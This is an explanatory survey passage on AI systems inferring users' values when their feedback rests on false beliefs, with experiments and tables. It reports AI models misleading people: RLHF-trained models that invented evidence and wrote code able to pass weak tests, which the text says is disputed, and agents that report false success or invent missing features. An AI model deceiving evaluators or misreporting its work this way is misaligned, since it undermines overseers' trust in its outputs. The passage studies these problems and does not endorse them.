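GeReL samples pairs of reward and belief because there are too many to list. A belief here includes a probability for every result of every action in every state. GeReL starts with a normal distribution over rewards and a distribution over possible beliefs about each action. It draws samples from these, calculates the ratings each sample predicts, and shifts the distributions towards the samples whose predictions match the real ratings. The priors limit how far the distributions shift.

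Gong and Zhang tested it with simulated users on a seven-by-seven grid that had a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One user thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped, and another had all four directions wrong. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the truth, with lower numbers being better:

| Method | Swapped: reward error | Swapped: belief error | All wrong: reward error | All wrong: belief error |
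|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| An older joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| A standard learner, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

With the swapped actions, both learners that assumed the user had correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. If the user wants the robot at the top and thinks "down" takes it up, she gives high ratings to a robot that keeps choosing "down". The learner assumes she knows that "down" takes the robot to the bottom, so it infers that she wants it there.

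A small study with real people used a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but then it may spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants expected the opposite before watching either robot. On a five-point scale, they rated the added risk of a spill at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 versus 2.83).

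From people's ratings of seven short runs, GeReL inferred that they thought the humanoid was more likely to spill and cared more about keeping it dry, which matched their answers. The version that assumed correct beliefs got the comparison between the two groups backwards, inferring that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. This doesn't mean it inferred that people wanted their robots to get wet.

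The evidence is thin. Only 12 people per group were left after the researchers removed invalid responses, and the differences in their answers were only just statistically significant (p = 0.047 and 0.027). The check on values also uses only one question per person. Still, it compares the values with something people said about themselves, which the food-truck experiments did not do.

Gong and Zhang respond that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof concerns a learner that knows nothing about how people turn goals into behaviour, whereas GeReL assumes a specific rule. They accept that several pairs of reward and belief may still fit the ratings equally well. When that happens, GeReL depends on its priors, as the learner in the trip example did. In later work, which Shaheen and colleagues summarise, Gong and Zhang showed that a substitute reward function can capture the mismatch when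 a robot only needs to behave as people expect. This task is much easier because the robot doesn't have to separate what people want from what they wrongly believe.

### Learning the errors from data

All these methods assume in advance that people make a particular kind of mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ask whether a system could learn what mistakes people make. They give the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the wrong bias might infer that the student enjoys working through the night.

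One method trains a neural network to imitate a person's planning, so that it takes a world and a reward function and outputs what she would do. The system then searches for the reward function that makes the network reproduce her behaviour. Two versions of the method add different assumptions to try to get around the impossibility proof. In the first, the system knows the person's rewards on some tasks and learns her planning from those tasks. In the second, it knows none of her rewards but assumes that she plans fairly well, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to her behaviour.

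The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, some of whom underestimated or overestimated the chance of slipping. The score is the reward an agent earns by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the best possible reward. The method in the last column replaces the network with an exact planning calculation and assumes the person plans almost perfectly.

| Simulated person | Network, assumes perfect planning | Network, assumes noisy choice | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact, assumes near-perfect planning |
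|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Underconfident and noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning how people plan worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network planned rather poorly. For a person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned networks recovered about 87%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. The table supports that conclusion for people who made no random errors. For the noisy, overconfident person, however, the exact calculation recovered less than 9% because it treated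 her random errors as deliberate choices.

The false beliefs themselves did surprisingly little harm, since the exact calculation recovered 97.5% for an overconfident person even though it assumed she was well informed. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because someone who eventually reaches the best place on the grid reveals where it is, even if she takes a foolish route. Ruth, by contrast, rarely chooses the better option.

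When the network learned the rewards and the planning together, without first imitating a perfect planner, it predicted people's actions on new grids better than the other methods did but recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward. For the overconfident person, it predicted 72.8% of actions correctly, against 63.7% for the version that started from perfect planning. Milli and Dragan also found that a method can be better at predicting behaviour without being better at inferring values.

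### What people think the AI is trying to do

These methods model a person's beliefs about the world, or about what a machine's actions lead to. A person working alongside an AI also forms beliefs about the AI's aims, and acts on them. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and an AI who must put out a fire using both an extinguisher and a hydrant. The hydrant is closer to the person, but if she sees the AI moving towards it, she may go for the extinguisher instead. A learner that ignored her beliefs about the AI might conclude that she prefers the extinguisher.

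Their model assumes that a person infers the AI's goal by the same kind of weighing, with the AI as the one being watched:

B(g | moves so far) ∝ λ(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · π(a_t | s_t, g)

Here λ(g) is how likely she thought goal g was at the start, and π is how she expects someone with that goal to move. The full formula also includes how the world responds to each move. Yu and colleagues assume that she expects the AI to move as people do, and people rarely take the shortest path. In a game played by 190 online workers, the shortest path predicted only 45% of people's moves, while a network trained on human play predicted 79%.

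In a separate test, 200 workers watched an agent move and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. They were right only 59% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The belief model matched their guesses 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a version that expected shortest paths. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their model, but predicting that everyone would guess correctly would have matched 59% of the guesses. An AI knows its own goal, so it could make that prediction without any model of beliefs.

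The belief model was more useful for making the AI's behaviour easier to understand. Yu and colleagues trained an AI with rewards for moves that let the belief model infer its goal. People who watched ordinary agents identified the goal 55% to 60% of the time, and they did much better with agents trained this way.

In the main experiment, 400 workers each played 30 games with one of five AI partners. The pair could not talk, and they earned points if both reached the same type of goal, a star or a triangle. The partner trained with the belief model did best, significantly better than one trained only on how people move (p < 0.0001). In one layout, it moved towards the star at once, and 10 of 12 people followed. A partner trained by playing with copies of itself moved in a direction that did not make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people reached the same type of goal.

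The benefit of the belief model depends on people trying to interpret the AI's moves. With simulated partners who tried to, the AI with the belief model scored 0.77, and the AI trained only on how people move scored 0.66. With simulated partners who ignored the AI's moves, the AI with the belief model scored lower, at 0.58 against 0.63. Yu and colleagues also assume that people always interpret an AI the same way, although this may well change as they get used to it.

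None of these games required the AI to learn what people wanted, because both players earned points for the same known outcome. For value learning, the AI would have to infer both the person's goal and her beliefs about the AI's goal at once. The experiments suggest that this would be easier if the AI's aims were obvious from what it does, because fewer people would be wrong about them and the AI would have fewer false beliefs to separate from people's values.

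### Beliefs that show up in conversation

Most chatbot users reveal their beliefs in words, which a list of grid positions doesn't help interpret. A language model could apply the same reasoning to a conversation by proposing several belief-goal pairs and judging how likely the user's message would be under each. The user who pasted in ten rows of a spreadsheet might have thought the chatbot couldn't open files, or she might have needed only a rough estimate. If she had added "since you can't see the whole thing", the first explanation would be far more likely.

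*MMToM-QA* (2024) tests whether AI models shown a person looking for something at home can infer her goal given her belief, or her belief given her goal. For instance, someone walks past a cupboard, fails to find what she wants elsewhere and still doesn't go back to the cupboard. A model that is told what she is looking for should infer that she doesn't think it is in there. In other questions, a person is about to open a container that doesn't hold what she wants, and the right answer is that she falsely believes it does.

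These questions are about where objects are in a house. A model could answer all of them correctly and still fail to detect that its user thinks it can't open files. To test for that, researchers would need conversations with users and a separate record of what each user believed about the assistant, for example from asking them beforehand. They would also need to know what each user wanted, since a model that inferred the belief correctly could still be wrong about the goal.

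## Recovering what a user meant from an instruction based on false assumptions

People leave things out of an instruction when they can imagine only one way for the AI to carry it out. If they are wrong about what the AI can do, it may follow the instruction exactly and still produce something they did not want. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats the instruction as evidence about the outcome the user expected and tries to recover that outcome.

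### Tea from the top of the cupboard

In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest way is to use some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. She prefers the good leaves but hasn't thought to say so. Instead, she tells the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders.

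The robot can't follow this plan, but it can still learn from it. To do so, it needs a description of her beliefs about the robot, including that it can climb, so that it can simulate the plan as she imagines it. In the end state she expects, there is a cup of tea made from good leaves, and the robot has climbed the ladder, which stands next to the cupboard. If she cares only about the tea, the robot can try to reach the good leaves another way.

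Let G be the facts she asked for, S all the facts in the end state she expects, and G* the facts she really wants. The method assumes that

G ⊆ G* ⊆ S

She wants everything she asked for, and her own plan would bring about everything she wants. If the robot can achieve all of S by any route, it can go ahead without asking, because the result will include whatever she wanted. It needs to ask only when it can't achieve all of S.

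The robot asks about one fact at a time, because a general question such as "Is that all you want?" would not help much. As Mechergui and Sreedharan point out, she would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, because she can't imagine tea without it. But she could easily answer if the robot asked whether she would mind tea made without water.

### Choosing what to ask

The length of the user's plan gives the robot a clue about which facts matter to her. The method assigns each fact f a probability using a version of the noisy-choice formula:

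P(f is in G*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(plan) − C(f)|)

C(plan) is the number of steps in her plan. C(f) is the number of steps in the shortest plan that she believes would achieve both f and what she asked for.

Her plan has five steps. Suppose she knows that the robot could make tea from the poor leaves in two. Wanting the good leaves would explain the three extra steps, since the shortest plan she knows for getting them also has five. At β = 1, "the tea is made from the good leaves" therefore gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. "The kettle is warm" gets only exp(−3), or about 0.05, because the two-step plan would also warm the kettle. But "the robot has climbed the ladder" also gets a weight of 1, because that takes five steps too. The formula gives the same weight to what she wanted and to her way of getting it, so the robot has to ask.

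The robot then estimates how likely each answer is to settle whether it can satisfy her. The only fact it can't achieve is having climbed the ladder. If she insists on that, no plan will work, and if she doesn't, the robot can achieve everything else. Asking whether she insists on it gets the highest possible value, so by the paper's formulas one question should be enough. In ten runs, however, the program asked 4.2 questions on average and as many as 8.

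The robot gives up if she confirms a fact, or a combination of facts, that it can't achieve. It acts as soon as it finds a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about. In the worst case it asks about every fact, so it always finds an acceptable plan if there is one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from planning competitions. They removed one fact from each goal and gave a simulated user an exaggerated idea of what the agent could do. In 13 problems, the agent could achieve the whole expected end state and asked nothing. In the other 12, the method often saved few questions. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, the agent asked 6.4 of 7 possible questions on one problem and 7.3 of 8 on another. The paper attributes this to the small number of facts in Blocksworld, but three of the five parcel-delivery problems also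 took about 10 or 11 questions out of 12. One planetary rover problem took 29 out of 55, far more than most people would answer about one task. Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting what the user could want, not from ranking the questions.

### What a hand-written reward reveals

When developers write a reward function by hand, they have some idea of how the agent will respond. Suppose someone wants a cleaning robot to go to the kitchen. She gives it 10 points for arriving and takes away 1 point per step. The robot can go along the hallway or take a shorter route through the living room, which has wet paint on the floor. She thinks the living room door is locked, so she doesn't include a penalty for driving through the paint. But the door is open, so a robot that maximises her reward will drive through the paint.

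*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) represents the user's expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. If x(s) is this frequency for state s, a user who expects the robot to enter the kitchen but never the living room expects x(kitchen) > 0 and x(living room) = 0. Limits can also apply to groups of states and to probabilities, such as a small permitted risk of ending up somewhere dangerous.

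In this framework, a user accepts a reward function if every policy she thinks the agent might choose would meet all her expectations in the environment she believes in. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real environment violates at least one of those expectations. Her reward for the cleaning robot, for example, is misspecified only because the door is open. "Misspecified" here describes the reward she wrote, not the system's feedback model.

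### Two switches

Inverse reward design, an earlier method, looks for the reward function the user ought to have written by treating the one she wrote as evidence about it. But Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no reward function that works both in the environment the user believes in and in the real one.

The proof uses an agent with two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing more after reaching either. The supervisor is mistaken about which switch is which. She will accept a reward function only if it makes the agent press the switch she believes is safe, but that switch leads to the unsafe state. She would therefore reject any reward function that led to the safe state.

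This example depends on the agent earning rewards only for pressing switches. If it could earn a point for arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both environments. The supervisor would expect the agent to press one switch, but the agent would know that the other one leads to the safe state and would press that instead.

The theorem doesn't depend on this feature, though. Suppose someone wants a drone to photograph a volcano. She expects at least a 20% chance of a photograph and at most a 10% chance of losing the drone. She believes there is only one way to fly, which meets both limits exactly. The drone can also stay at home. Staying at home and coming back without a photograph both earn nothing. If a photograph earns 1 point and losing the drone costs c points, she thinks it will fly only if 0.2 − 0.1c is above 0, so c must be less than 2.

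In reality, the drone can fly low, with an 80% chance of a photograph and a 20% chance of being lost, or fly high, with a 30% chance of a photograph and no risk. Only flying high meets her expectations, and the drone prefers it only if 0.3 > 0.8 − 0.2c, which means c > 2.5. No value of c works in both environments, even though her expectations are the same in both and the drone can meet them. An AI that recovered her expectations could therefore succeed where one that passed on a single corrected reward would fail.

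### From a reward to questions

The algorithm in "Expectation Alignment" handles a simpler case, in which the user wants the agent to visit some states and never visit others. It assumes that she expects the agent to act optimally. If some optimal policy in her imagined environment visits a state, she can't be counting on the agent to avoid it, or she would have rejected the reward. So she might want the agent to avoid only those states that no optimal policy visits in that environment. By the same reasoning, she might want it to visit only those that every optimal policy visits.

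In the cleaning example, every optimal policy in the user's imagined house takes the hallway to the kitchen, and none enters the living room. The algorithm therefore marks the living room as a place she may want avoided, although nothing in her reward function indicates this. It also marks the hallway as a place she may want visited.

The algorithm finds these states by linear programming, a standard way of maximising a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are x(s, a), the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s. Two constraints ensure that the frequencies come from a possible policy and that this policy is optimal:

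Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s | s′, a′) for every state s

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) = V*

The first sum runs over the actions in s, start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 otherwise, and T gives the probabilities of moving between states in the user's imagined environment. V* is the highest total reward possible in that environment. To test whether the user might want a state avoided, the program maximizes visits to it under the constraints. If the maximum is zero, no optimal policy visits that state. To test whether she might want it visited, the program sets visits to zero and checks whether any solution remains.

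Another linear program then searches for a policy in the real environment that meets all these possible expectations. The policy may violate some of them, but the program minimizes the penalty for doing so. If the penalty is zero, the agent acts without asking. Otherwise, it asks about the states where the policy fell short, such as "Do I need to avoid the living room?" For states the user wants visited, the paper's constraint requires a frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies, so a working version needs a small positive minimum.

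Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with simulated users who were wrong about things such as obstacles or doors. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which rewarded every state the user might want visited, penalised every state she might want avoided, and could not ask questions. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

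| Task | Grid | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The algorithm queried the user about only a small fraction of the cells and took less than four minutes on average, even on the largest grid. An older method that also uses queries solved none of the problems within half an hour. The algorithm broke no expectations, but its design guarantees this when it is given the user's beliefs and she answers correctly, and the tests met both conditions.

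### When the system is wrong about the user's beliefs

Suppose the cleaning robot wrongly assumes that the user knows the living room door is open. In the environment it assumes she has in mind, the best policy for her reward goes through the living room. The algorithm infers that she may want the robot to visit the living room and avoid the hallway. The robot drives through the paint without asking, because its plan meets every expectation it inferred.

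Goal alignment can fail in the same way. If the robot wrongly thinks the user believes the tin at the top contains decaffeinated tea, the end state it simulates will contain decaffeinated tea. The good leaves will not be in S, so the robot will never ask about them. If it can achieve everything in the wrong S, it will ask no questions, and the user will discover the mistake only when she sees the result. This risk would be greatest in the 13 planning problems that needed no questions.

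A plan can help the robot catch some of these errors, because the plan should work in the environment the user believes in. If the robot thought she knew it couldn't climb, her plan would make no sense, and the robot could infer that it had misjudged her beliefs. A reward function doesn't provide this check, because it has an optimal policy in any environment.

The assumption that the user expects optimal behaviour also matters. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a summary of Skalse and Abate's work, learners that assume optimal behaviour are highly sensitive to error, while those that assume noisy choice tolerate at least moderate error. "Expectation Alignment" includes a version for users who might expect any reasonably good policy. This version has to consider every state that at least one such policy visits and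 every state that at least one avoids, so it will probably need to ask more questions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the user's beliefs from her behaviour, as Reddy and colleagues and Gong and Zhang do. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, instead let the system consider many possible sets of beliefs. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She also wants to see the city centre, but she doesn't mention this because she doesn't know about the metro and thinks every route crosses the river and passes through the centre. The metro would take her to the museum without letting her see the centre.

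Tulli and colleagues' method collects every place that would be unavoidable under at least one of the possible sets of beliefs, then looks for a route that includes them all. If there isn't one, it asks questions, planned to minimize their expected number. It first asks about places the agent can't reach on any route to the goal, and they prove that this order is optimal. On eight-by-eight grids, the method asked about 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a method that asked about every candidate, but on one of the four kinds of grid both methods asked 3.2.

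The result still depends on which beliefs the system considers. Tulli and colleagues note in the later conference version that the set of beliefs can contain every possible model of the environment. The system would then have to treat every place as a candidate, because any place is unavoidable in some imaginable city. A smaller set means fewer questions, but it may leave out what the tourist believes. The method also assumes that the agent should deliver what she expected, although she might prefer the metro if she knew about it.

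### Language-model agents

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested language models on the goal alignment problem. For each of 500 planning problems, the models received the real starting situation, the starting situation the user believed to be real, the user's plan and part of her goal, and had to name the rest of the goal. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the best models, found between 44% and 75% of the missing parts, depending on the kind of problem. It named all of them without adding any wrong ones in only 15% to 56% of cases.

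No model asked a question unless told to, though the prompts asked for an immediate answer. Having the models question a simulated user gave mixed results. Gemma-4-26B went from 13% to 42% fully correct answers in Blocksworld, while Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on the rover problems. After asking questions, Qwen added goals the user didn't have in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The simulated user, another language model, often simply listed the goals and sometimes made false statements, so these figures may not carry over to real conversations.

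The tea robot knows that it can't climb. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether language-model agents recognise such limits. They took tasks that agents could solve, removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, and told the agents to stop if a task was impossible. The agents carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. Human checkers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of these tasks were impossible, so faulty tasks can explain few of the failures. Agents that carry on can invent a missing button or field, or report success too early (*MIRAGE-Bench*, 2025).

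Goal alignment stops at recognising that a request is impossible, but a user who can't have everything she asked for usually still wants something. *AWARE-US* (2026) studies agents that must infer the user's priorities to choose which condition of an impossible request to relax.

In software projects, an agent can often find out where the user's beliefs are wrong. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out, and who asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. She presumably thinks that a payment that times out has failed, so a retry would charge the customer only once. But according to the logs, most of these payments went through, so the module would charge people twice. By simulating what the module would do if her beliefs were true, as in the tea example, the agent could tell that she wants a single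 charge.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol met all five on its first attempt in 64% of tasks when the instruction spelled them out, but in only 11% when the instruction reflected the owner's partial understanding. Success rates for the eight strongest models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. These models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally. In 10 of 100 audited failures, the agent acted on the owner's false belief although the records contradicted it. More often, agents made up a rule where the project already documented one, or ignored a problem that their own tests had revealed.

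Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined real coding sessions and judged 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. Agents noticed and adapted in only 19% of those cases. The researchers also wrote 390 test cases with the help of a language model. In one, a user sees a missing-package error and asks the agent to reinstall the package, but it is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment.

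Models usually gave better solutions when told to work out the user's beliefs first and use them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, and the model also scored higher this way than with a general instruction to reason step by step. But Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on cases about personal preferences.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect information about a user by giving models descriptions of the user's beliefs and background taken at random from other cases. Every model scored lower on average than it had with no description, whereas correct descriptions generally raised scores.

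## Experiments that change people's beliefs and measure their feedback

To test most methods for separating values from beliefs, researchers have simulated people and programmed their false beliefs. An experimenter can test whether real people's feedback depends on their beliefs by giving similar people different beliefs, without changing their goals, and comparing their feedback.

### A competent car and a crashing car

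In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, online workers compared clips of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers first randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. A second group watched the car start from the same place, drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw no video. The researchers told all the workers that their preferences would help improve the car, and asked those who had seen a video to write down which skills the car still needed.

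Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. The overtaking went well, so a person who judged only what happened in the clip had little reason to object. A person who thought the car drove badly might still prefer that it stay behind, because it could swerve the next time it overtook.

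People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen competent driving (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If there were no ties, this would mean that a randomly chosen person who saw the crash would give a more cautious answer than a randomly chosen person who saw competent driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the competent driving video), so we can't tell from this study whether the crash made people more cautious, the competent driving made them bolder, or both.

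It is also unclear how much the videos changed people's beliefs about the car. The researchers had GPT-4 score the written comments from 1 to 10, and the comments scored lower after the crash video. But people wrote their comments right after watching the video, and anyone who described a crash would get a low score, whether or not they expected the car in the later clips to crash too.

The biggest doubt is about which answers the researchers counted. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, which required them to strongly prefer normal driving to hitting a guardrail or running a red light, and to be extremely confident about it. The researchers then randomly dropped a few people to make the groups equal, with 46 in each. They averaged only the answers that people said they were extremely confident about, to reduce noise from confused or uncertain participants.

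This filter could create a difference where none exists. Suppose people in both groups prefer the cautious clip in eight pairs and the fast clip in seven. Those who saw the crash are extremely confident about six of their cautious choices but only three of their fast ones, so two thirds of their answers that count are cautious. Those who saw good driving are extremely confident about six of each, so half of their answers that count are cautious. The groups now look different, although a learner that recorded only choices would get the same data from both. The paper gives no result for the less confident answers, so this remains possible.

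The result fits the paper's belief-based preference model, in which evaluators imagine how the agent will behave. But the researchers did not check whether this model predicts people's answers better than other models do.

### The same goal on slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled trial with 211 people. Participants all had the same goal, which was to help an elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe. Others read that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. The best route runs straight past the holes on stable ground but goes the long way round on slippery ground. If people act on their beliefs, the two groups should therefore choose different routes despite sharing a goal.

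Participants never saw the elf move, because watching it slip or succeed might have changed their beliefs. They rated how likely it was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave feedback in three ways, by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made the elf stop and plan again from there. The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

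They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the text's effect on feedback came from the change in belief. The analysis first estimates how much the text changed people's ratings of the danger. It then estimates how much feedback differs between people who read the same text but rate the danger differently. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part that passes through belief. The rest of the text's effect is the direct effect.

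All participants first saw pictures of dry grass and ice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to plan routes on one of the two and analysed the two groups separately. The effects in the table are in standard deviations. The negative numbers mean that the text about stable ground lowered people's sense of danger and moved their feedback towards the shorter routes.

| Ground shown in the tasks | Text's effect on belief | Belief's effect on feedback | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect |
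|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

Neither interval includes zero, which is good evidence that belief played a part. In total, the text shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in each group. Changes in belief accounted for a little over half of that shift among people who planned on grass and about a third among people who planned on ice, though the difference between the two indirect effects was not statistically significant.

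The researchers found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and obstacles, so a developer probably can't avoid the problem by switching between kinds of feedback.

The researchers assigned the texts at random but could not assign the beliefs, so personal traits can still bias the mediation analysis. A timid person, for example, may rate the edge as dangerous and choose long routes whatever she believes about the ground. The estimated effect of belief would then include some of the effect of timidity. To reduce this bias, the researchers adjusted for a danger rating that each person gave and a route that each person chose before reading the text.

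The direct effect has several possible explanations. A single question with five possible answers measures a belief crudely, so some of the belief's influence is probably counted as part of the direct effect. People may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to take, but the text about slippery ground begins with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other begins with "Relax". The researchers also mention that planning on dangerous ground may have felt harder.

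Most participants were undergraduates, with an average age of 20, and 97% were affiliated with one American university. Other people probably also avoid ground they think is slippery, but the effect could be larger or smaller in other groups. The texts also described extreme conditions, and many real misconceptions are subtler.

A more important limit for value learning is that the belief was about the ground, not the AI. Nobody had to judge how clever the elf was or what it was trying to do. The driving study tried to change a belief about the AI, but its evidence is weaker. It would be odd if people took slippery ground into account but ignored a bad driver, so the two studies together make it likely that beliefs about an AI affect feedback. They provide much less evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary use.

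### False beliefs that come from the AI's answers

Training could also create false beliefs, by rewarding a model for answers that look right to evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers asked people to judge each model's output from before and after RLHF, giving them three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

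They earned more for correct judgements, so an evaluator who approved a wrong answer had most likely made a mistake about it. She had no reason to want wrong answers. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers:

| Task | Reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
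|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

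*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) disputes what this result shows about RLHF. Chandna and colleagues reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence "not comprehensive", but doubt that the original experiments reveal much about standard RLHF with paid annotators.

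The programming experiment also differs from ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar tests. A program that passed the simple tests but failed the hard ones therefore received the full reward in training, and it had a good chance of fooling evaluators who wrote simple tests.

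Before RLHF, evaluators already approved more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions, a figure that does not depend on the disputed training. A learner that treated their approval as a sign of what they wanted would often be learning from a false belief. It is still an open question whether ordinary RLHF makes such beliefs more common.

### Correcting beliefs and changing how people answer

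Even if a developer should change people's beliefs, it isn't obvious how to do it well. The elf experiment suggests that a few sentences can have a large effect, since the texts changed people's danger ratings by about one standard deviation. This offers some support for the recommendation in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* to tell evaluators about limits they might not expect, such as a car's inability to turn sharply. The paper warns that evaluators may need some technical knowledge to understand such information.

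Letting people watch the AI may not be enough to correct their mistaken beliefs about it. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user might never allow the AI to try the action that would prove her wrong.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to correct people's beliefs about how a robot learns. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to sudoku, using tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed what it should learn. The robot ignored the typed words and learned only from the tokens. It learned "blue" from three blue tokens and "different colours" from three tokens of different colours. A teacher who typed "large" but showed three small tokens would teach it "small".

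One group received feedback from a program that used a language model to compare what the teacher had intended with what the robot had learned. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned anything, so a teacher who meant to teach shapes but accidentally taught colours would get positive feedback. A third group got no feedback from the program. All three groups could watch the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round.

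The first group taught the robot best, with an average score of 10.5 out of 13, compared with 9.5 for the second group and 8.9 for the third. Its advantage over the third group was clear (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the second was only just significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, p would be about 0.10.

The program may have used a different feedback rule from the one Richter and colleagues published. They define the mismatch as 1 minus the fraction of learned concepts that the teacher had intended. In one of their examples, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours, but the robot learns only about colours. The formula gives a mismatch of 0 because she intended everything the robot learned, but they report 0.5.

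The first group also did not feel that they understood the robot better. When they were asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, their average answer was 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 in the second group and 2.28 in the third. They may have learned which moves worked without learning why, which would help them less with a different robot. Or the feedback may have made them notice how often they were wrong.

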